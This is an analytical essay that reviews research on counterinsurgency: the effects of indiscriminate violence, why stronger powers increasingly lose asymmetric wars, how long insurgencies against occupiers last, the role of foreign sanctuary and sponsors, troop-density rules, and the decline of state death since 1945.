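Differences in how long the studies tracked outcomes explain only part of the disagreement. Lyall measured attacks over ninety days, while Dell and Querubin followed hamlets for up to three years, long enough for grievances to lead people to join the insurgents. But Kocher and colleagues found harmful effects within about three months, nearly the same period as Lyall's.

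They suggest that the choice of outcome matters more. A village may have few attacks because the insurgents have been driven out or because they control it so completely that they have nobody to attack. Falling attacks in Chechnya could therefore be consistent with growing insurgent control. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for every result, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased both attacks and insurgent control.

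The insurgents' strength is a more promising explanation. The Vietcong had a disciplined party, help from North Vietnam, and Soviet warnings when American bombers approached their headquarters. Villagers who wanted the Vietcong to leave had little hope of forcing them out. In Chechnya, the insurgents had no comparable backer and were organized village by village, so their neighbours could put pressure on them. By Lyall's figures, their numbers fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 active fighters by 2005. This fits fairly well with Kalyvas's argument that people who face indiscriminate violence will turn to a rival only if the rival can offer some protection.

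The scale of violence could matter too, though more of it probably doesn't always change resistance in the same direction. Lyall recorded an average of about one strike per settlement in more than five years, whereas a typical hamlet in Dell and Querubin's sample had fire near homes in about one month out of four. Between these two studies, more violence went with a worse result for the side using it. Yet a Vietcong official said his movement was strongest in villages that had escaped shelling and weaker where shells fell often. The political scientist David Elliott, whom Kalyvas cites, concluded that light shelling helped the Vietcong and heavy shelling hurt them. Very heavy fire can empty the countryside, leaving insurgents with nobody to feed or hide them.

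Italy did this deliberately in Libya. In 1930 its army forced about 100,000 people from the eastern region of Cyrenaica into camps, where tens of thousands died, then built a barbed-wire fence along the Egyptian border to cut off supplies. The Italians captured and hanged the resistance leader, Omar al-Mukhtar, in September 1931, and the revolt collapsed within months. The case shows that indiscriminate violence can crush a rebellion if a government is willing to destroy much of the society it rules. But Italy used isolation and mass internment together, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. A government that does this also loses most of the taxpayers and workers who, in Liberman's account, make conquest profitable.

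Better data could settle some of this. Researchers would need to measure both attacks and control in the same places for several years, and trace where victims' relatives went and whether they fought. A war in which the insurgents lost their foreign supplies partway through would be especially useful. If shelling increased resistance before the supplies stopped and reduced it afterwards, the insurgents' ability to protect people would probably explain the difference between Vietnam and Chechnya. If shelling had the same effect in both periods, the difference would need another explanation, such as how the insurgents organized themselves or what the researchers chose to count.

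## Why stronger powers have lost more of their wars against weaker opponents

The United States lost the Vietnam War even though it was about fifty times as strong as North Vietnam by a rough measure used in *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001). The paper multiplies each side's population by its number of troops, then halves the stronger side's figure because a great power has commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops.

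Arreguín-Toft calls a war asymmetric if the stronger side's strength, after he halves it, is still at least five times the weaker side's. His list has 197 such wars between 1800 and 1998, and the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The measure ignores wealth and technology, so some of the weaker winners are surprising, such as Japan in its war with China in 1894–95.

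The weaker side has done better in each half-century than in the one before. Adrien Schu gives these figures in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a review of the book that Arreguín-Toft later wrote on the subject:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
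| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

### Which wars account for the trend

Moving the dividing line to 1945 makes little difference. On the 2001 list, the weaker side won 12 of the 35 wars that began from 1900 to 1944 (34 percent) and 26 of the 51 that began later (51 percent). Dating wars by when they ended changes the weaker side's share of wins in each half of the century by no more than about three percentage points.

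Colonial wars matter much more. In roughly 80 of the 110 nineteenth-century wars on the list, the stronger side was a European power or the United States fighting outside Europe, usually to conquer territory or put down a revolt. Separating these wars from the rest gives approximately this result:

| Wars won by the weaker side | 1800–1899 | Since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Against a European power or the United States, outside Europe | 10 of 80 | 11 of 14 |
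| All other asymmetric wars | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Most of the trend comes from the wars in the first row, though a few wars could go in either. In the other wars, the weaker side's share of victories rose only from 30 to 40 percent, which could easily be chance with so few cases. Dropping the nineteenth-century colonial wars but keeping Algeria and Vietnam would produce a rise from 30 to 52 percent.

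The decline in victories over insurgents extends beyond Western powers. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who relied on guerrilla warfare. The great powers defeated 81 percent of the insurgencies they faced before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, many of which were fighting rebels at home in the later period, the share fell from 80 to 33 percent.

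The size of the decline depends partly on what counts as winning. Lyall and Wilson credit a government with victory only if it destroyed the insurgency or made no political concessions, and compromise settlements have become more common since the 1960s. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli considered only whether a foreign power achieved military success against insurgents. They found a smaller decline than Lyall and Wilson did, with the success rate across 66 wars falling from 72 percent before 1946 to 48 percent afterwards.

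### Does the match of strategies decide who wins?

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies fit together. A *direct* approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, while an *indirect* approach tries to destroy its will. The stronger side's indirect approach is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly by attacking civilians. The weaker side's is guerrilla warfare. He predicts these winners:

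| | Weaker side fights conventionally (direct) | Weaker side fights as guerrillas (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side attacks enemy forces (direct) | Stronger side, quickly | Weaker side |
| Stronger side uses barbarism (indirect) | Weaker side | Stronger side |

When both sides use the same approach, nothing protects the weaker side from the stronger side's power. Wars with opposite approaches dragged on longer, lasting 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7 years for the others. Guerrillas avoid the battles that a conventional army wants, and people under bombardment tend to become more determined while their army goes on fighting. A government that promised a quick victory then has to escalate or look incompetent, and opposition grows at home.

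The stronger side won 77 percent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 64 percent of the 22 in which they used opposite approaches. Arreguín-Toft reports win rates for these two groups but not for each of the four combinations. He attributes the trend to what each side learned from the Second World War and its aftermath. Western and Soviet armies prepared for tank battles in Europe, while rebels in Asia and Africa copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods. The share of asymmetric wars fought with opposite approaches accordingly rose from 6 percent in 1800–1849 to 22 percent in 1950–1998.

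This change in strategies is too small to explain much. If the weaker side had always won 23 percent of wars with matching approaches and 64 percent of the others, the change would have raised its overall share of wins from about 26 to 32 percent. Its share actually rose from 12 to 51 percent. Schu similarly objects that the weaker side's share rose from 7 to 32 percent even among wars with matching approaches, so something other than the mix of strategies must have changed.

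Some of the best-known defeats also don't fit the theory. Arreguín-Toft classifies France's war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as matches of strategy, so the stronger side should have won both. He lists Vietnam as a match too, although in a footnote to the article he describes the approaches there as opposite. He answers that barbarism can win the fighting but lose the peace. That describes Algeria fairly, but it means that the match of strategies did not decide who ended up governing the country.

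Guerrilla warfare may not be an especially strong choice for the weaker side. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) found in *Does Warfare Matter?* that governments tend to win irregular civil wars, while rebels more often win conventional ones. But rebels who can field a regular army are usually stronger already, so this doesn't mean that guerrillas would do better to fight conventionally.

### Armies that lost touch with the population

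Lyall and Wilson attribute these defeats to the way modern armies are built. Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder from the country they were fighting in. Soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole these supplies, so they dealt with villagers constantly and learned who held power locally and who was feuding with whom. They were often brutal, but they had the information to choose their victims, which Kalyvas considers essential.

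A mechanized army brings fuel and spare parts from home, so it needs the villagers less. Its soldiers live on large, isolated bases, and many of them drive, repair or supply vehicles, which leaves fewer to patrol on foot. Lyall and Wilson date the shift to mechanized armies to November 1917, when British forces combined tanks, aircraft and artillery to break through the German lines at Cambrai, in northern France.

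To test the idea, they ranked armies in 167 wars since 1918 by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The estimated chance of defeating the insurgents was 50 percent lower for the most mechanized quarter than for the least, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 89 percent. Since 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. This comparison is less convincing because states may send helicopters to the wars they expect to be hardest. But the link with mechanization held even among wars in the same decade, so other changes over time are less likely to explain it.

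They also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had an armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers and patrolled mostly in vehicles. The 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68 soldiers, and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. Tips from Iraqis to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week in January 2004. The 101st arrested about 11 people a day and faced about five attacks a day. The 4th arrested 33 a day, many of them innocent, and faced more attacks than any other American division. But patrolling on foot was more dangerous, and the 101st lost 84 soldiers while the 4th lost 34.

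This comparison is suggestive, but the 4th had the harder area. It included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, while the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had welcomed the invasion. Wilson had also been the 101st's chief of plans, so he was assessing his own division. The 101st's success also did not last. In November 2004, months after a smaller force replaced it, insurgents overran most of the police stations in Mosul, the largest city in the area.

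Timing is another problem, since governments' win rate peaked between 1850 and 1875, decades before Cambrai. Lyall and Wilson attribute the early decline to railways, which let armies bring more supplies from elsewhere. Armies that used railways did somewhat worse, but they used them in only 22 wars, and the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

### Unequal stakes and democratic publics

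Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that the stronger side often loses because it has less at stake. Insurgents may be fighting for survival, but a distant great power is not, so it limits its effort. The war also competes with the public's other demands on the government. If victory doesn't come quickly, opposition to the war grows among voters or, in a dictatorship, among rival members of the elite. The insurgents then only need to hold out until the great power gives up.

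Arreguín-Toft replies that governments often convince themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought the South African War of 1899–1902 because it believed control of the Cape protected the route to India, and with it the empire. He adds that if unequal power causes unequal stakes, the weaker side's share of victories should have stayed constant among wars with similar power ratios.

I find the second objection less damaging than the first, because the stakes can change while the ratio of power stays the same. Around 1900, a European government that gave up a colony might have seen a rival take it, but by 1960 its rivals were giving up their own colonies.

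Vietnam fits Mack's account well. Arreguín-Toft himself concludes that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, and that the United States left because its public had turned against the war. Schu reasonably infers that each side's willingness to continue decided the outcome. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Great Powers, Small Wars*, Larisa Deriglazova's 2014 book on asymmetric conflicts since 1945 also emphasizes the great power's loss of political will.

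Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that this weakness is particular to democracies, because educated middle-class voters will accept neither the casualties of a long war nor the brutality that might shorten it. In 1957 French troops used torture to break the insurgents' organization in the city of Algiers. News of the torture strengthened opposition to the war in France and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country in 1962.

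But dictatorships lose such wars too. Portugal was a dictatorship when it fought insurgents in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. In April 1974 army officers who were tired of these wars overthrew the government, and the new government gave the colonies independence. Mack expected rival elites in a dictatorship to do what voters do in a democracy, so this case fits his argument but not Merom's.

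Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that most research covers only democracies, so it cannot show whether dictatorships do any better. Democracies also tend to fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers, while dictatorships mostly face rebels at home. When Lyall compared similar wars, he found no link between democracy and a war's outcome or length. Zhukov found, in almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, that democracies were more likely to succeed, though regime type was not always the strongest predictor. These results are strong evidence against Merom's general claim, even if his explanation is right about Algeria.

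### Nationalism, outside support and colonial troops

If nationalism spread during the twentieth century, foreign rulers should have found insurgents harder to defeat. Lyall and Wilson's results fit this. Being a foreign occupier made no measurable difference to the outcome before 1918, but afterwards it cut the estimated chance of victory by 59 percent. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the unusually good or bad records of particular countries. Occupation is also a crude proxy for nationalism, which can inspire rebels against a home government too.

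Outside support is a stronger predictor. Since 1918, governments have been 87 percent less likely to defeat insurgents who had both foreign aid and sanctuary in a neighbouring country than insurgents who had neither. The confidence interval extends to an impossible 119 percent, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Outside support also helped insurgents before 1918, so it can explain the trend only if it became more common. It probably did, because decolonization created many independent states that could shelter rebels from neighbouring countries, and the Cold War gave rebels foreign patrons.

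In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), MacDonald argues that nineteenth-century empires won because they had colonial institutions in place that supplied local troops and allies. He rejects explanations based on the structure of armies or the motivation of insurgents. His argument agrees with Robinson's view that empires depended on collaborators, and it would explain why the trend is concentrated in Western powers' wars outside Europe. By contrast, the United States arrived in Iraq in 2003 without such institutions, disbanded the Iraqi army and had to build a new one during an insurgency.

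Local troops were not always enough, however. More Muslim Algerians served with the French army than fought for the insurgents, and by the early 1970s about half of Portugal's soldiers in its African wars were local recruits, yet both empires lost. Colonial institutions may therefore explain why conquest took few resources in the nineteenth century better than they explain why France and Portugal gave up in the twentieth.

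### Wars since 2000

Recent wars are hard to add to these lists because apparent victories are repeatedly reversed. In a 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft treated the war in Afghanistan as one the United States had won in a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Some defeats have also been reversed. He lists the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka and the Chechen war of 1994–96 as defeats for the stronger side, but Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Russia regained control of Chechnya in a second war.

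The two main lists also treat unfinished wars differently. Arreguín-Toft counts them as losses for the stronger side, even when a government has contained a rebellion for decades, while Lyall and Wilson leave out any insurgency that was still unresolved at the start of 2006.

Stronger powers have continued to fail against weaker opponents. Saudi Arabia and its allies intervened in Yemen in 2015 but could not drive the Houthi movement from the capital. France withdrew from Mali in 2022, after nine years, with jihadist groups still spreading. But the stronger side won in Chechnya and Sri Lanka, so the overall record looks much like that of the late twentieth century. We can't tell from a handful of well-known wars whether the weaker side's share of victories is still rising.

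Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also qualifies as asymmetric. Russia had about 144 million people and 900,000 troops, while Ukraine had about 43 million people and 200,000 troops. Multiplying population by troops and halving Russia's total still makes Russia almost eight times as strong. Ukraine defended itself mainly with a conventional army, so Arreguín-Toft's theory would predict a quick Russian victory. But Russian troops retreated from around Kyiv within six weeks, and the war went on for years. Foreign weapons and Ukraine's greater stake in the outcome explain this better than how the two sides' strategies matched.

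## How long insurgencies against occupiers last and what ends them

An invader can often take a capital within weeks, but the violence that follows may last for years. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999 that killed at least 1,000 people. Half lasted less than three months, according to Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010). The civil wars they counted in the same period typically lasted about six years. American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and reached central Baghdad within three weeks, but were still fighting insurgents in Iraq eight years after the invasion.

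RAND compared seven cases of nation-building, from West Germany to Afghanistan, and estimated that a new democratic government needs at least five years to take hold. This is a different measure from how long an insurgency lasts, because the government may still be fighting insurgents after five years.

### How long insurgencies last

*How Insurgencies End*, a RAND report by Connable and Libicki (2010), covers 89 insurgencies, 73 of which had ended. The median length was ten years, and 14 of the 73 lasted more than sixteen. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, and 19 had mixed results, such as a settlement that gave each side part of what it wanted.

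Connable and Libicki began with Fearon and Laitin's list of 127 civil wars, dropped 51 that mostly looked more like coups or brief uprisings than insurgencies, and added a few others. Nearly half of the dropped cases had ended within two years, so removing them raised the typical duration. Ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for the length of an established insurgency, but probably too long for one that has just begun.

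In the RAND data, governments won seven of the 14 finished insurgencies that lasted more than 16 years, and insurgents won four. These results don't support the view of many writers on guerrilla warfare that insurgents win if they simply hold out. But most of these governments were fighting at home and could not withdraw, whereas an impatient occupier can.

When insurgents win, they tend to win suddenly. In the summer of 1958 the Cuban government sent an army of at least 30,000 against about 300 full-time rebels. The offensive failed, soldiers deserted in large numbers, and the government fell within six months. In August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. A losing insurgency is more likely to shrink over several years, often leaving a small group that refuses to stop fighting.

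### Occupiers and home governments

The RAND data do not cleanly separate insurgencies against foreigners from those against home governments. Connable and Libicki treat a colonial power as the government, but they treat an invader that sets up a local government as that government's foreign helper. The Soviet war in Afghanistan therefore counts as a war fought by an Afghan government with Soviet help.

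The closest they come is grouping insurgencies by their goals. Insurgents who wanted independence or majority rule won eight of nine finished wars. In the other 64, governments won 27 and lost 18. This suggests that foreign rulers do much worse than other governments, but the first group includes the insurgency against South Africa's white government, which was not foreign, and leaves out the war in Afghanistan.

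For a more direct comparison, the table gives RAND's dates for fourteen finished insurgencies against a colonial power, an annexing state, or an invader that had installed the local government.

| Territory (foreign power) | Insurgency | Length in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina (France) | 1946–54 | 8 | France left |
| Malaya (Britain) | 1948–60 | 12 | Insurgents lost; independence in 1957 |
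| Kenya (Britain) | 1952–56 | 4 | Insurgents lost; independence in 1963 |
| Algeria (France) | 1954–62 | 8 | France left |
| Tibet (China) | 1959–74 | 15 | Insurgents lost |
| Namibia (South Africa) | 1960–89 | 29 | South Africa left |
| Eritrea (Ethiopia) | 1960–93 | 33 | Insurgents won independence |
| Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau (Portugal) | 1962–74 | 12 each | Portugal gave up all three |
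| Western Sahara (Morocco) | 1975–91 | 16 | Cease-fire; Morocco kept most of the territory |
| East Timor (Indonesia) | 1975–2000 | 25 | Indonesia left |
| Cambodia (Vietnam) | 1978–92 | 14 | Vietnam left in 1989; settlement |
| Afghanistan (Soviet Union) | 1978–92 | 14 | Soviet troops left in 1989; government fell in 1992 |

The median insurgency against an occupier on the RAND list lasted thirteen years, slightly longer than the median for the whole list, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The foreign power kept the territory in only two cases, Tibet and Western Sahara. Britain defeated the insurgents in Malaya and Kenya but gave both countries independence.

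This record makes foreign rulers look weaker than they were. The 51 cases that Connable and Libicki dropped include the Soviet Union's wars against insurgents in Ukraine and the Baltic states, and the 1947–48 revolt against France in Madagascar. The foreign power won all of these, mostly within a few years.

### When an insurgency is over

Deciding who won can be difficult even when the facts are clear. In both Kenya and Algeria, the colonial army had largely beaten the insurgents militarily before the colonial power left. RAND counts Kenya as a government victory and Algeria as a government defeat. These labels are defensible because the French left under much greater pressure than the British, but both cases would count as defeats if judged only by who governed afterwards.

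Dates are also uncertain because insurgencies can restart. Peru seemed to have destroyed the Shining Path, a Maoist group, in 1992, but it reappeared about ten years later. In Western Sahara, the 1991 cease-fire broke down in 2020.

An insurgency against an occupier could usefully be counted as over if deaths stay below a fixed level, such as 100 a year, for at least five years after the occupier's combat troops leave. By this standard, the war in Cambodia lasted about twenty years instead of fourteen, because it ended only when the last Khmer Rouge units gave up in the late 1990s. The insurgency in Iraq did not meet the standard after American troops left in 2011, and the one in Afghanistan never came close.

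Governments need to judge how a war is going long before anybody can apply such a test. Connable and Libicki recommend watching desertions, defections and the number of tips from civilians, but these signs can mislead too. In the year after the communists' Tet Offensive of 1968, reported defections to the South Vietnamese government rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000. The Vietcong were getting weaker, but the American public was also turning against the war, which mattered more.

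### How sanctuary keeps an insurgency alive

Insurgents did much better when they could retreat to another country, particularly one that let them stay. These are Connable and Libicki's figures for finished insurgencies:

| Sanctuary abroad | Government won | Mixed | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5 | 3 (14%) |
| In a state that could not keep them out | 3 | 4 | 3 (30%) |
| In a state that let them stay | 12 | 10 | 20 (48%) |

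Willing hosts often supply weapons and money as well as land, so the bottom row partly reflects the effect of foreign aid. The middle row has only ten cases, too few to show how much a hiding place helps insurgents without that aid.

Idean Salehyan explains in *Rebels without Borders* (2009) why access to foreign territory helps insurgents. An army usually has to stop at a border, because crossing it could start another war, but insurgents can cross whenever they like. More than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 have used foreign territory. There they can rest, train, store weapons and recruit, often among refugees who have their own reasons to fight.

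An insurgency of 20,000 fighters that loses 5,000 a year won't shrink if camps abroad train 5,000 replacements a year. If the host country closes most of the camps and only 2,000 replacements arrive each year, the insurgency shrinks by 3,000 fighters a year and disappears in less than seven years, so the occupier wins without killing more people each year than before.

Sanctuary also makes a settlement harder to reach, according to Salehyan. A government can't easily tell how strong insurgents abroad are or check whether they have disarmed, so it has less reason to trust an agreement. While the insurgents are safe, they also have less reason to accept a poor one. The host country gains influence over the talks because it can expel the insurgents or arrest their leaders.

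### The Taliban in Pakistan

After the United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001, their leaders escaped to Pakistan and settled around the city of Quetta. Many fighters regrouped in the tribal areas along the border, where Pakistani forces rarely went. The Taliban recruited among Pashtuns, who live on both sides of the border, and in refugee camps and religious schools. Fighters could recover in Pakistan during the winter and return to Afghanistan in spring. By 2006 the Taliban had taken control of several districts in the south.

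Killing the insurgents' leaders had little lasting effect. An American drone strike killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in Pakistan in May 2016, and the movement named a successor within days.

Pakistan's army fought some militants in the tribal areas even as parts of the state reportedly gave the Afghan Taliban money and supplies. The United States could not press Pakistan too hard, because many of the supplies for American troops came through the country. Pakistan closed the supply routes for seven months after an American air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011.

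Pakistan also influenced the negotiations. In 2010 it arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's second-in-command. Afghan officials said he had been in contact with their government. Pakistan released him in 2018, after the United States had decided to negotiate, and he signed the withdrawal agreement in February 2020.

Connable and Libicki thought losing sanctuary in Pakistan would cut the Taliban off from a main supply base and their best recruiting ground, and roughly halve their support among fellow Pashtuns. But the Taliban would still have had bases in southern and eastern Afghanistan. Sanctuary probably explains their survival after 2001 better than their victory in 2021, when they already held much of the countryside and the Americans were leaving.

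Salehyan also argues that sanctuaries cause conflict between states, and this one eventually did. After 2021 the Pakistani Taliban, a separate but allied movement, attacked Pakistan from Afghanistan. The two countries' forces fought along their border in October 2025.

Insurgents with sanctuary abroad can lose ground at home. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq lost most of Anbar province after Sunni tribes turned against it and American reinforcements arrived, although it could still move people and supplies through Syria. Its bases inside Anbar had mattered more than its routes through Syria. But its successor, Islamic State, rebuilt itself partly in Syria before it captured Mosul in 2014.

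### When a sponsor stops paying

Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two thirds of the wars that had a clear winner. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they won only about one in five. But sponsors may abandon insurgents who are already losing, so the loss of support could be an effect of failure as well as a cause.

Greece is better evidence that losing a sponsor matters. Yugoslavia sheltered and armed the communist insurgents there until July 1949, when its leader, Tito, closed the border because the insurgents had sided with the Soviet Union against him. The war ended within months. But the Greek army had also doubled in size and gained a better commander, and the insurgents had begun defending fixed positions, where the army could destroy them.

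A government that depends on foreign support is also vulnerable to losing it. The United States halved its aid to South Vietnam between 1973 and 1974, while China and the Soviet Union kept supplying the North. By late 1974 South Vietnam had grounded a fifth of its air force for lack of fuel and parts. Afghanistan's communist government outlasted the Soviet withdrawal but fell in April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid stopped and weeks after an important general, Abdul Rashid Dostum, changed sides.

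Governments with foreign troops or aircraft fighting for them won less often than governments without significant outside help: 4 of 17 finished wars, compared with 22 of 48. This doesn't show that the foreign forces reduced their chances of winning, because foreign powers usually intervene when a government is already in trouble.

### What distinguished the winners

In *Paths to Victory* (2013), another RAND study, Paul, Clarke and colleagues compared 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. They set aside twelve, mostly wars against colonial rule or apartheid that they thought the government was bound to lose. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59.

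All 28 winning counterinsurgent forces reduced the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning their recruits, weapons, money and information. They also showed commitment to winning and adapted when the insurgents changed their methods. Cutting tangible support often mattered more than winning over the population, because many insurgents got what they needed from abroad.

Governments that relied mainly on force won 17 of 44 wars, while those that also tried to address people's reasons for supporting the insurgents won 11 of 15. After adopting effective methods, a government took about six years on average to win, so an occupier that needs four years to adopt them should expect the war to last about ten.

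These findings may not apply well to occupiers, because excluding the colonial wars removed many cases in which the government was foreign. "Commitment" is also much easier to recognize in a government that won.

Hindsight affects Connable and Libicki's results too. They relied on researchers' judgements of factors such as each side's popularity, and the researchers knew who had won. Leaving aside wars of secession, very popular insurgents won ten wars and lost two, while unpopular ones won four and lost eleven. The pattern is plausible, but researchers may also have judged some insurgents to be popular because they won.

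Connable and Libicki combined eleven variables, including sanctuary and state support, into a score that fitted past outcomes well. Forecasting is a fairer test, and the score suggested that governments would win 14 of the 16 unfinished insurgencies and reach a mixed result in the other two. Afghanistan was one of the 16, and its government lost completely. In their separate look at that war, most of their individual findings had favoured the Taliban, who had a willing host and were fighting in a poor, rural country. They also classed the Afghan government as a democracy in name only, and such governments had won just one of the seven wars with a clear winner.

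### Is there a minimum number of troops?

In 1995 James Quinlivan, a RAND mathematician, compared the number of soldiers and police with the population in past operations. Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. That ratio became a rule of thumb, and in 2006 the US Army's counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 per 1,000.

At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, a country of 25 million, about the population of Iraq in 2003, would need 500,000 of them. At 25 per 1,000, it would need 625,000. If foreign soldiers filled all 500,000 positions and spent two years at home for each year abroad, the occupier would need an army of 1.5 million. The US Army had about 500,000 active soldiers in 2003. John McGrath, who also studied past campaigns, proposed 13.26 per 1,000, which would require about 330,000.

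The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that Quinlivan based his ratio of troops to inhabitants on only 13 cases. France exceeded that ratio in Algeria and lost. The United States occupied Japan with fewer than 5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, though it faced no insurgency there. Even the figure for Malaya is doubtful because it leaves out the Home Guard, a militia that may have had hundreds of thousands of members.

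The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in 2011 on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that campaigns with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but neither 20 per 1,000 nor any other ratio reliably separated success from failure. Governments may send more troops to the hardest wars, which would make troops look less useful than they are.

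Researchers disagree about how much troop numbers matter. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) summarizes seven large studies, including one by Goode at the US Army's Center for Army Analysis that found a statistically meaningful link between troop density and outcome. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Researchers are more likely to find a link if they calculate density using only the people who live where the fighting is, and if they call a campaign successful whenever the army avoids military defeat. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies need more troops per inhabitant when fighting abroad than at home, and that protecting civilians takes more troops than hunting insurgents.

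The American military eventually dropped the rule. According to Small Wars Journal, its 2013 and 2014 manuals contain no recommended force levels.

Iraq shows how hard it is to measure the ratio of troops to inhabitants. In March 2004 there were about 140,000 foreign troops in the country, or roughly 6 per 1,000 inhabitants. Adding 50,000 troops in Kuwait and 205,700 Iraqi soldiers, police and guards raises the figure to about 16. But nearly 74,000 of those Iraqis belonged to a force that guarded buildings, and many of them did not turn up for work. By 2007 the combined total had reached 610,000, above 20 per 1,000, and violence fell sharply. That decline cannot be attributed to the extra troops alone, because nearly 100,000 Sunnis, many of them former insurgents, joined militias on the American side in the same period.

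## Can a state still be conquered and kept?

Edelstein counts only occupiers with no long-term claim to sovereignty, so his failure rate does not cover conquerors who meant to stay. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) provides much of the missing data. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if its people, laws and borders survive. The Dominican Republic died in 1916, when American Marines took over its government, and revived when they left in 1924. States can also die by agreement, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990.

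### How often states have died

Fazal's book counts 207 states that existed at some time after 1816. By 2000, 66 of them had died, most violently, as Linda Kinstler (2026) recounts in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות*. An earlier article by Fazal counted 202 states, of which 50 died, 35 of them violently. These figures come from Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the article. According to the notes, the article counted only states with at least 500,000 people and either diplomatic recognition or membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations.

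*The Return of Conquest* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. Violent state deaths almost stopped after that. At the earlier risk per state, about one state would die each year today, because the world now has about three times as many states. The student notes give a hazard ratio of about 0.06, which means a state's risk of violent death in any year was about 94 percent lower after 1945 than before.

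Attempts to absorb a whole country have been rare enough since then to list the best-known ones:

| Target | Attacker | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | North Korea | 1950 | American-led forces drove the attackers back |
| South Vietnam | North Vietnam | 1975 | Absorbed, and still part of Vietnam |
| East Timor | Indonesia | 1975 | Annexed; Indonesia left in 1999 |
| Kuwait | Iraq | 1990 | Annexed; a coalition expelled Iraq within seven months |
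| Ukraine | Russia | 2022 | Russia failed to take Kyiv but holds about a fifth of the country |

North Vietnam, the only attacker to conquer a state permanently, shared a language and nationality with the people it conquered. No country has conquered a member of the United Nations and kept it.

The list of recognized states leaves out most of the peoples whom European empires conquered. *How States Die* (Lemke, 2025) also counts groups that controlled territory without recognition, as Somaliland did for more than thirty years after 1991. Including them adds a great many state deaths.

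### States between two rivals

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. She explains that each rival fears the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage. Both might prefer to leave it independent, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, and whichever waits may lose it to the other. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

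The student notes give a hazard ratio of about 2.4 for buffer states. If an ordinary state had a 0.5 percent chance of violent death each year (an invented figure), a buffer state's chance would be 1.2 percent. Over fifty years, the chance would be 22 percent for the ordinary state and 45 percent for the buffer state.

Military strength and alliances made no measurable difference to a state's risk of violent death. Lemke's much longer list also shows no link between a state's strength and its survival. Diplomatic ties seem to have mattered more. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. Fazal thinks this kind of diplomatic slight often came before an invasion, but Britain may have chosen not to open missions in states it already expected to take.

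Her argument is less convincing when she extends it to the Dominican Republic, which did not count as a buffer in her data. She argues that American fear of Germany made it resemble one, but if a rival across an ocean is enough, almost any small state could be called a buffer.

### Why did states stop dying?

Fazal attributes the decline of conquest mainly to a norm against it, a shared belief that taking another state's territory by force is unacceptable. Governments wrote versions of this norm into the League Covenant in 1919 and the UN Charter in 1945. Her best evidence is that powerful states kept invading others but stopped changing their borders. The Soviet Union installed a new government in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia, but neither annexed the country. On this view, imposed regime change partly replaced conquest.

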